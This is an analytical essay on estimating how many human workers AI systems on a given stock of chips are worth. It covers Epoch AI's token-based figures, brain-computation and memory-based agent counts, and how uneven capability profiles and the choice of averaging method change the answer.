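# Counting AI systems in human equivalents, and what uneven abilities do to the count

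## What a human-equivalent count claims

A human-equivalent count is an estimate of how many people it would take to match the work of AI models running on a given stock of computers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described a future system running as millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, the available chips could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that a company like OpenAI already had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000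 to around 300 million.

Forecasters of economic growth want a human-equivalent count because labour limits output. Chip makers can double the stock of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow, so if AI could fully substitute for workers, the workforce and the economy could grow many times faster than they do today. Epoch AI makes this argument but adds that 7 million human equivalents is still a small number, since the world's working population is more than a hundred times larger.

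Human-equivalent counts matter so much in forecasts of research because they are large compared with the staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reaches expert level in research and running costs are like today's. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise infers that AI progress would be much faster with far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) turns the count into a growth rate. It multiplies tenfold yearly growth in effective training computation by 2.5-fold growth in the computation for running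 models to get 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort, compared with at most 4% a year for human researchers.

The other main use of these counts is to estimate AI's effect on jobs, and they have been used both to reassure and to alarm. In the newsletter post *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed converts the world's AI chips into workers and concludes that they could replace only about 1% of knowledge workers, even if language models could do every white-collar task tomorrow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists mass unemployment among his worries even if these people are peaceful.

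### The terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, the OpenAI model behind the 7 million figure, probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token it generates.

To get from tokens or FLOP to people, a forecaster needs an exchange rate: the number of tokens, operations or agent-hours to treat as equal to one hour of a person's work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on a computer, and an agent-hour is an hour of its operation.) A human-equivalent is the amount of AI operation that, in the forecaster's judgement, does the same work as one person in the same time, on a stated set of tasks. The count follows by division:

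human-equivalent count = total AI capacity ÷ capacity needed for one human-equivalent

Suppose a company's machines generate 10 billion tokens an hour, and a forecaster treats 10,000 tokens as an hour of human work. The machines then count as 1 million people. If the forecaster uses 100,000 tokens instead, the same machines count as 100,000 people.

A human-equivalent is also different from a copy of a model. The copies Amodei describes take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million of them at the lower speed would make 10 million human-equivalents, if speed is what the work needs.

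A human-equivalent count applies only to a stated set of tasks. Epoch AI restricts its count to tasks that AI systems can already perform, but people can easily leave out this restriction when they repeat the number. Which tasks qualify depends on the system's capability profile, meaning its performance in each domain rather than a single overall score. These profiles are uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can finish in hours or days, although AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The extreme case is a savant profile, which is far above human level in a few domains and below it in others.

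### Able, productive, or a replacement

People use "human-equivalent" for three different claims. The first is that a system is as able as a person. Amodei's definition is mostly of this kind. The system he describes can prove unsolved theorems, use every interface available to a remote worker, and independently carry out tasks that take days or weeks. A developer with only enough chips to run one copy would still have built a system of that ability, but the count would be tiny.

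A human-equivalent count may also mean that a system is as productive as a person on a given task, producing as much acceptable work per hour or per dollar. An exchange rate can express this. The most demanding claim is that a system can replace a person in a job, so that the employer could let the person go and still get all of that person's work done.

AI agents can add to a company's output without replacing its employees, as they have at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person also rose. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, engineers made 5.1 times as many code commits (saved changes to a program) each in mid-2026 as at the end of 2025, legal workers handled 3.1 times as many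 contracts and salespeople 1.7 times as many deals. Over a year, the company tripled in size and its technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Counting agent-hours as people would make six in every seven workers at Anthropic machines, which could wrongly suggest that the payroll was shrinking.

The agents could write the code, but they still needed people to direct them and check their work. TechRadar reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, spent around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention had become the bottleneck, limiting the work as a whole because the other parts could not replace it.

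A company growing this fast can hire some people while replacing others, and something like replacement does seem to be happening at the junior level. NDTV reports that juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, and that around a third of machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. More commits do not necessarily mean better code, a limitation noted in the study, and two of its four authors are economists at Anthropic, studying their employer's product. The waiting time is harder to dismiss. An agent can match an engineer at writing code and still leave much of the engineer's job undone.

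### From the count to its consequences

Forecasts of growth and employment depend on AI systems replacing, or nearly replacing, human workers. Dividing a token count by an exchange rate gives, at best, a measure of productivity on some tasks. Inferring an effect on growth or employment from that measure requires four premises.

1. AI work and human work exchange at a fixed rate.
2. The rate holds across all the tasks a person does.
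3. Units add, so that a million human-equivalents do a million times the work of one.
4. Economic value follows the count.

Few forecasters would accept all four claims. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, and Amodei discusses at length what a "country of geniuses" could not speed up. But a reader who predicts output or unemployment directly from "7 million digital workers" assumes all four. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

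Even on one fixed set of tasks, the number of people an AI agent counts as depends on whether the forecaster compares time or cost. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave people and AI agents the same tasks, and the agents took 88.6% less time. Measured by time, one agent did the work of almost nine people. The human workers charged $24.79 per task on average, against $0.94 for an agent running on GPT-4o and $2.39 for one running on Claude Sonnet 4, so the cost ratios were about 26 to one and 10 to one. Those models are old now and the ratios will have changed, but time and cost still give different counts. Neither measure accounts for quality. The paper notes that the savings depend on the agents' work being good enough, and that people may still have to check it.

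The rate can vary much more between different tasks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on economic growth, builds on the old observation that perception and movement, which come easily to people, take far more computation than reasoning does. Its model uses 10^14 FLOP for the equivalent of an hour of cognitive work and 10^21 for an hour of physical work. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, but if they were right, computers equivalent to 10 million people doing cognitive work would be equivalent to only one person doing physical work. Some tasks have no rate at all because, as Epoch AI also points out, people can do them but current AI systems cannot with any amount of inference.

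The rate has to hold only for the work a forecast covers. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on it for AI research, a job he describes as reading the literature, coming up with ideas, running experiments to test them and interpreting the results, all of it on a computer. In a forecast for the whole economy, the rate also has to hold for nurses and roofers.

Even the boldest users of human-equivalent counts expect progress to speed up by much less than the count grows. Aschenbrenner expects a million times more research effort to speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, and calls that conservative. The gap is partly because experiments need chips, and the supply of chips does not grow along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues add that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, and that some of the most valuable research is hard to divide among many researchers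 working at once.

Amodei himself gives the best argument against inferring economic value from the count. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, he writes, and hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. He wants forecasters to ask, for each kind of work, how much additional intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Cell cultures and animal experiments cannot be rushed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a clinical trial has to meet legal requirements however clever its designers are. He still thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major biological discoveries by ten times or more, and that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the obstacles over time. The return on intelligence therefore differs from field to field and from decade to decade,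 which a single number of geniuses cannot convey.

Horsepower is an older unit of the same type that proved useful. In the late eighteenth century James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower, which he fixed at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute. A brewer whose horses turned a mill could see roughly how many of them an engine would replace. Horsepower measures the rate of mechanical work, and it stays the same whether the engine grinds malt or pumps water. Two engines driving the same shaft deliver the sum of their power. Watt did not claim to have measured everything a horse does.

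No single physical quantity measures human work, so a forecaster has to choose a proxy, and that choice largely determines the answer. Epoch AI reached 7 million workers by comparing tokens, but comparing FLOP with an estimate of the human brain's computing power gives about 100,000 for the same hardware.

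## How the counts are calculated

To calculate a human-equivalent count, a forecaster has to express the total capacity and one person's share of it in the same unit. Most recent counts use tokens:

human-equivalent count = tokens the computers generate in a day ÷ tokens treated as one person's working day

Other forecasters divide FLOP by FLOP, or work out how many agents fit into the chips' memory.

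### Epoch AI's 7 million, step by step

Epoch AI began its October 2025 estimate with OpenAI's hardware. It estimated from press reports that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a common unit). It assumed that 44% of these, or about 480,000, were running models rather than training them or running experiments. Chips that serve language models run well below their rated speed, so Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30% of that speed. On those assumptions, OpenAI had about 10^25 FLOP a day for inference.

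Epoch AI then had to estimate GPT-5's compute per token from a guess at the model's size. It assumed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, with two operations per parameter. This gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay to use the model in their own products brings the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two methods has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

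The hardware method estimates how much OpenAI's machines could produce, while the usage method estimates how much customers asked them to produce, so the usage figure would be too low if many chips stood idle. As a check, Epoch AI cites Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI writes 35). The comparison is loose because "processed" may include text the models read as well as text they wrote.

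To convert a person's working day into tokens, Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because people think far more than they speak or write. Over eight hours, that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million people.

This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that, so it tried a second conversion rate based on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

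Epoch AI combined the two approaches to reach its median of 7 million and the wide interval around it. The median is close to 7.5 million, the geometric midpoint of the range from METR's tasks, and less than a tenth of the thinking-speed figure. The estimate therefore mostly reflects software work. The task-based rate is better than the thinking-speed rate because it compares work finished by AI systems with work finished by people, but nobody has shown that it holds for accounting or legal work.

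### Dividing by a brain

An older method divides a computer's operations per second by a human brain's, instead of counting tokens. The estimate for the brain usually comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the funder Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at tasks, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

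OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day, divided by 86,400 seconds, is about 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second. By this method, that is equivalent to 116,000 brains running round the clock. People work about eight hours a day, so it is also equivalent to 347,000 full-time workers.

Epoch AI rounds the result to 100,000 workers and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate. But the median of that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times as large. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of about 50 million. If both estimates count eight-hour workers, which is the fair comparison, the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

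Uncertainty about the brain figure could by itself explain most of the remaining 20-fold gap. If 10^14 FLOP/s were enough, the count would rise to about 3.5 million, half of Epoch AI's median. A more serious problem is that Carlsmith's number describes what a computer might do with software as good as the brain's, and GPT-5 is a different program with different abilities. Dividing by 10^15 gives the same count whether the chips run the best model in the world or a poor one.

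### The same tokens under seven rates

Forecasters who convert people into words also disagree about how many words a person produces. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed ten words a second, or 13.33 tokens, as a generous total for everything one person writes, thinks and says. Aschenbrenner assumed an internal monologue of 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Epoch AI's thinking speed, although both are meant to measure the same activity. Forecasters could instead use typing speed, about 52 words a minute (1.16 tokens a second), or reading speed, about 238 words a minute (5.28 tokens a second). The highest of these rates, Davidson's, is about 11 times the lowest, typing speed.

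The table applies each rate to the same 19 trillion tokens a day. For the brain method, the table shows the rate that would produce 347,000 workers.

| What stands for a person's work | Tokens per eight-hour day | People matched by 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading | 152,000 | 125 million |
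| Thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Writing, thinking and speaking (Davidson) | 384,000 | 49 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain computation at 10^15 FLOP/s | about 55 million | 350,000 |

The first five rates measure only how fast words are produced. A model that produces 50,000 unnecessary tokens before answering a simple question therefore gets a higher count than one that answers immediately. With the rate from METR's tasks, the wordier model's count falls, as it should, because it uses more tokens per finished task.

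The count also depends on whether the forecaster includes all tokens processed or only those written. An agent rereads its earlier text at every step, and this rereading makes up most of its traffic. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing all those tokens by a human word rate would give nearly seven times as many workers as leaving out the rereading.

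### Averaging over uneven abilities

A forecaster can correct a word-based count with a term for capability per token. It equals 1 when a model needs as many tokens as a person for the same work, and 0.1 when it needs ten times as many:

human-equivalent count = (tokens per day × capability per token) ÷ tokens in a person's day

The rate from METR's tasks already includes such a correction. Comparing it with the rate based on thinking speed gives GPT-5 a capability per token between 0.03 and 0.3 on software work. If a model needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, Epoch AI's count of 80 million would fall to 80,000.

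Capability per token varies with the kind of work, so a forecaster who wants a single number has to average it, and might call a system human-level overall if the average is about 1. This can greatly overstate what an uneven system can do. Suppose a job is half drafting documents and half checking them against records, and a model scores 1.9 on drafting and 0.1 on checking. The average is 1, which implies that a person's daily ration of tokens, eight hours' worth, is enough for one person's daily work. But four hours of drafting takes 2.1 hours' worth of tokens (4 ÷ 1.9), and four hours of checking takes 40 (4 ÷ 0.1). The day's work takes 42.1 hours' worth instead of 8, so the model counts as 0.19 of a person (8 ÷ 42.1). If the scores were 2 and 0, the average would still be 1, but the model couldn't finish the job with any number of tokens.

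If the model spends half its tokens on each activity, it produces one person's worth of work, but 95% of that work is drafting. The plain average is therefore right only for an employer who can use 19 hours of drafting for every hour of checking. For an employer who needs equal amounts of both, the correct average is the harmonic mean, which is 0.19 here because checking, the weak ability, uses nearly all the tokens.

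A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping separate counts for different kinds of work. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) starts from 6.8 million digital employees and estimates that they could do as much coding and document work as 68 to 680 million people. On tasks that require clicking through ordinary desktop software, it reports that agents are no faster than people and need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. If each step takes an agent as long as it takes a person, the same 6.8 million agents could do only as much of this work as 2.5 to 4.9 million people. The count for an office job that needs both kinds of work falls between these, depending on the mix.

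Multiplying by speed makes sense when the starting number is a count of running agents. A count that comes from dividing tokens by a human rate already includes the machines' speed, so multiplying by speed would count it twice.

### Counts for systems that do not exist yet

Forecasts use the same division, but the forecaster has to guess both numbers years ahead. In 2023 Davidson estimated the capacity by assuming that a developer would run a model on the chips that had trained it. He put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, those chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at about ten tokens a second each.

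He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take 100 times as much computation and each token ten times as much, so the number of copies would grow tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

The assumption about the compute needed to run a model now looks too high. It implies 10^13 FLOP per token for GPT-5, which is 17 to 100 times Epoch AI's estimate. In 2024 Aschenbrenner made a more accurate assumption, that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly flat. He noted that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. With flat costs the count grows as fast as the hardware, which helped him reach 100 million.

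The cost of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's guide to its research. A forecaster who counts how many workers of last year's quality the chips could support will therefore see the count rise even if nobody installs another chip. The count may rise by less than the fall in cost implies, because prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware. A forecaster who always counts copies of the newest model will see much slower growth.

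Davidson's assumption about hardware may be too cautious as well. A company that could sell the labour of AI workers would have good reason to rent chips from others, and there are plenty to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made another forecast in 2023, this time in years of work. He expected the developer of a language model in 2030 to have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of human work. The equivalent number of workers depends on how long the model takes to do that work. It would match 1.8 million people if it took one year, or 21.6 million if it took a month.

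The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, gives the number of copies and their speed separately. In its *Compute Forecast*, a leading company uses 6% of its computing capacity to run about 1 million copies of an AI research agent at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the two gives 50 million human-equivalents, if the work can go 50 times as fast. *AI 2027* measures most computing capacity in processing power, but for these agents it uses memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory.

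### Why memory gives a count of agents

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of what the agent has read and written so far. When that record is long, fetching can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* calculates both times and uses the longer one. The 2025 count accounted for memory only by assuming that chips run well below their rated speed. Epoch AI noted then that a more sophisticated estimate could model memory bandwidth directly.

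It has since changed how it measures chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares them on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. The new index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 more, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

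The change raises the estimated growth rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold by this index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's hardware had grown in line with the world's, the 7 million would become 18 million by arithmetic and 32 million by the index. Both figures would be extrapolations. According to the iXBT report, when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip managed only about half the predicted throughput.

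The largest recent count also starts from memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, argue that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. According to Epoch AI's figures for the full report, the result is 33 to 171 million agents using today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, it is about 1.9 billion.

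An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. It can run for all 168 hours of a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Li and Bye therefore multiply by 4.2 to convert 33–171 million agents into the working hours of about 140–700 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion agents into the hours of 8 billion employees. Slow construction of data centres could delay reaching these numbers.

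These counts are the number of sessions that the hardware can keep open. An agent that is stuck takes up as much memory as one that is solving the problem, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether any task gets done. Switching from the most capable models to DeepSeek, a cheaper one, raises the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58. If each agent were a human-equivalent, a company could create more than a billion workers by using worse models.

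Benchmarks for AI hardware have the same limitation. NVIDIA describes one, AA-AgentPerf, that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many a system can sustain while answering fast enough. Because the recordings fix what the agents do in advance, the benchmark tests the chips fairly but doesn't test the agents' work. Its sessions average about 27,000 tokens of text, a tenth of the stored text that Epoch AI's index assumes. Longer sessions take up more memory, so the same chips can hold fewer "agents" when each one needs more stored text.

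To convert the 33 to 171 million sessions into people, a forecaster needs to know how much work each session does. Suppose, for illustration, that each one generates 50 tokens a second without pausing, or 4.3 million tokens a day. At the rate from METR's tasks, one session then does the work of between half a person and five and a half people, and the total is between 18 million and over 900 million people. This range would apply only to software tasks that the models can finish. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee.

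Li and Bye acknowledge that their comparison covers only working hours and that the quality of agents' work varies. If the projections for memory hold, their figure is a good estimate of how much AI labour the industry is preparing to supply. They do not settle whether customers will want that much.

### Where the spread comes from

Part of the disagreement over today's counts comes from not knowing basic facts about AI companies. In Epoch AI's hardware calculation, the high and low estimates differ by a factor of 1.75 for the number of chips OpenAI has, 6 for how fully the chips are used, and 6 for the computation needed per token. Together, these could in theory produce a 63-fold difference. The errors are unlikely to line up that way, and usage data independently suggest about 20 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its own figures.

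Publishing the token counts would do little to settle the exchange rate between tokens and people. With the tokens fixed at 19 trillion a day, Epoch AI's own two rates give from 2.4 million to 80 million people, a factor of 33. The wider set of rates in the table gives from 350,000 to 570 million people, a factor of about 1,600. A better token count would change every row by the same proportion, so the ratios between rows would stay the same.

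Some of those rows deserve less weight. Typing speed leaves out nearly all of a person's thinking, and the brain figure is for software that nobody has written. Without them and the other pure word rates, only the range from METR's tasks remains. That range still spans a factor of ten because the number of tokens GPT-5 uses varies by task. More measurement would let a forecaster give a separate rate for each kind of task, but not one rate for all of them.

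Epoch AI calls its estimate a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It combined two rates because it did not know how many human tokens a GPT-5 token is worth. The upper end of its interval is 750 times the lower end, which reflects this uncertainty. Epoch AI expects the method to become more meaningful as AI systems take over more tasks, at least as a lower bound on their economic impact, because they will also do things that no person can.

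That expectation is right only if the exchange rate holds as the set of tasks grows. AI systems may use the most tokens on the tasks they learn last. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for a day of the work it can already do, and 100 million for a day of some new kind of work. With 19 trillion tokens a day, it counts as 19 million people on the old work alone. On a job split equally between the two, it counts as about 376,000 people, which is about 50 times fewer, even though the model has become more capable.

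## Whether ability can be put on one scale

To call a model 0.19 of a person, a forecaster has to turn several abilities into one number. A forecaster can sometimes rank two systems without doing this, because one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. For example, if a translation program is both faster and more accurate than its rival, it ranks first under any positive weights a buyer gives to speed and accuracy.

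If each of two profiles is better than the other at something, they can't be ranked until someone chooses weights. Suppose a system has 100 times a person's short-term memory but learns on the job at a tenth of a person's rate. If memory gets a weight of w and learning gets the rest, the system scores 100w + 0.1(1 − w) and the person scores 1. The system scores higher whenever w is above about 0.009, so a forecaster who gives memory a weight of 1% ranks the system above the person, while one who gives it 0.8% ranks the system below. Any two such profiles can be ranked either way, because each scores higher if nearly all the weight goes to an ability where it leads.

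Dominance, where one profile leads another in every domain, would be rare if abilities were unrelated. With ten domains, the chance that one of two unrelated profiles leads in all ten is 1 in 512. Dominance becomes common only if abilities rise and fall together.

### The case against a single scale

Many discussions of AI assume what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls the linear model of intelligence, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Narrow programs such as chess engines rank below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranks about level with people, and superintelligence ranks above them. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the pace of progress. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also need such a scale, because without one there is no quantity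 that could grow.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that a system can be good at one kind of goal and bad at another, and that there are a great many kinds. They also argue that there is no definitive way to divide goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type should count. If Model X rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different rating. They add that a single score loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate only weakly. They conclude that any overall scale of intelligence is an artificial composite, which other people could just as reasonably have built differently.

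The premise about weights is hard to dispute for intelligence in general, because "in general" doesn't specify what the ability is for. It is weaker against a forecaster who specifies the work. If the staff of a claims office spend 70% of their time reading files and 30% phoning claimants, those shares are a reasonable starting point for the weights. The premise about correlation is empirical, and may hold for people but not AI models, or the reverse.

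Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between a superintelligence, which exceeds people in virtually all domains, and a savant AI, which exceeds them only in some. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks, and she argues that AI need not pass through that stage before reaching superintelligence. Chatbots already surpass people in several ways, so developers would have to make them worse at some things to produce a strict AGI. People who expect a humanlike system to arrive first, as a warning, might be caught off guard.

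A defender of the linear model could accept all of that and still argue that a system's strengths and weaknesses might balance out at an overall human level, just as hikers on different paths to a summit all pass the three-quarters mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

Their argument is compatible with the idea of superintelligence, because exceeding people in virtually every domain is close to dominance, which needs no common scale. But they think savant-like systems are much more likely, since machines with a different architecture from humans will probably keep a different pattern of strengths. The difference in architecture is a stronger reason to expect uneven progress than to expect that people will stay ahead at any particular task, since chess engines work nothing like grandmasters and still beat them.

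Their practical advice is sound in either case. A bizarre mistake does not prove that a system is generally stupid, just as optical illusions do not prove that people are. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that a system has the other abilities that people with such a score usually have.

### Four averages of one profile

Choosing weights still leaves open how the weighted scores should combine. Take a system with a savant profile and set the human level at 1 in each domain. The system scores 100 in short-term memory, 50 in reading speed, 0.5 in judgement and 0.1 in learning on the job. All four domains get equal weight. The generalised mean of n scores is

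M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. The table also shows the effect of doubling the system's memory to 200 or its learning to 0.2.

| Mean | p | System's score | If memory doubles | If learning doubles |
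|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 37.7 | 62.7 | 37.7 |
| Geometric | near 0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | towards −∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that a surplus in one domain makes up for a shortage in another, point for point. Memory and reading speed supply more than 99% of the system's score, so it would still count as 37.5 people if its judgement and learning both fell to zero.

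With the geometric mean, a given proportional gain raises the overall score equally in any domain, so doubling the memory score has the same effect as doubling the learning score. A zero in any domain makes the overall score zero.

The harmonic mean is correct for jobs whose activities follow one another, like the earlier example of drafting and checking. If a person spends an hour on each of the four activities, the system needs about 12 hours for the same job, 10 of them for learning. But the harmonic mean works only if every score is a rate of work. Memory is a capacity, and a system that can hold 100 times as much text does not finish anything in a hundredth of the time. A judgement score of 0.5 might mean that the system decides half as fast or that it decides badly, and extra hours would make up only for the slowness.

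Using the minimum means assuming that nothing can make up for the weakest ability. This suits a production line where all the steps run at once and the slowest one limits the speed of the whole line.

The system scores exactly 1 when p is about −0.36, between the geometric and harmonic means. Forecasters who agree on all four abilities and their weights could still disagree about whether the system is above or below human level, because they use different values of p. The right value depends on the work, and economists study it as the elasticity of substitution.

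### Why one score works for people

Psychologists have long summarised people's abilities in one score. This works tolerably well because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which he called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts g's share of the variance in people's test scores at 40 to 60%. If two tests correlate at 0.6, people who score two standard deviations above average on one will score, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other. That is useful to an employer who can give only one test, although individuals may do much better or worse on the second test than the first predicts.

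A test of people also relies on abilities it never measures. Nearly every job applicant can remember last week and get better at a task by doing it. An employer does not need to test for these abilities, because applicants hardly differ in them. An AI system can get the same score without them.

Stored knowledge and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems may also be less closely linked in AI than in people. Psychologists call stored knowledge and skills crystallised intelligence, and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. People have limited study time and memory, which is partly why someone who knows a great deal of chemistry has usually had to be quick at understanding new chemistry. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they seem to retain much more of what they read. They can therefore pass a chemistry exam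 with less reasoning ability than a person would need, so their result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a problem that nobody has written about.

In later training, models also practise on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and can become very good at reasoning in the areas those problems cover. If that skill fades outside those areas, a test of fresh reasoning in mathematics would not predict fresh reasoning in a task such as managing a supplier. Whether it fades, and how quickly, is disputed.

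### A common factor among models

AI models' scores correlate too, which is a good reply to the points above. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from different categories, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. A model that ranks high at one kind of task usually ranks high at others.

Several studies have looked for a general factor by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 12 tests and found one strong factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Every test was related to this factor, and the composite of mathematics tests was related to it most closely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks and found a single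 factor that explained 75%. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also found a factor that explained 75%, using eight Danish-language tests. Krakauer got 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks, far more than the general factor, g, explains among people.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on which tests and models go into the analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each, and its first component explained only about half the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, was high for models that did well at operating computers and office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5. *Revealing the structure of language model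 capabilities* (2023), an early study by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that researchers have not yet established which tests cover AI's abilities, which took psychologists decades to do for human abilities.

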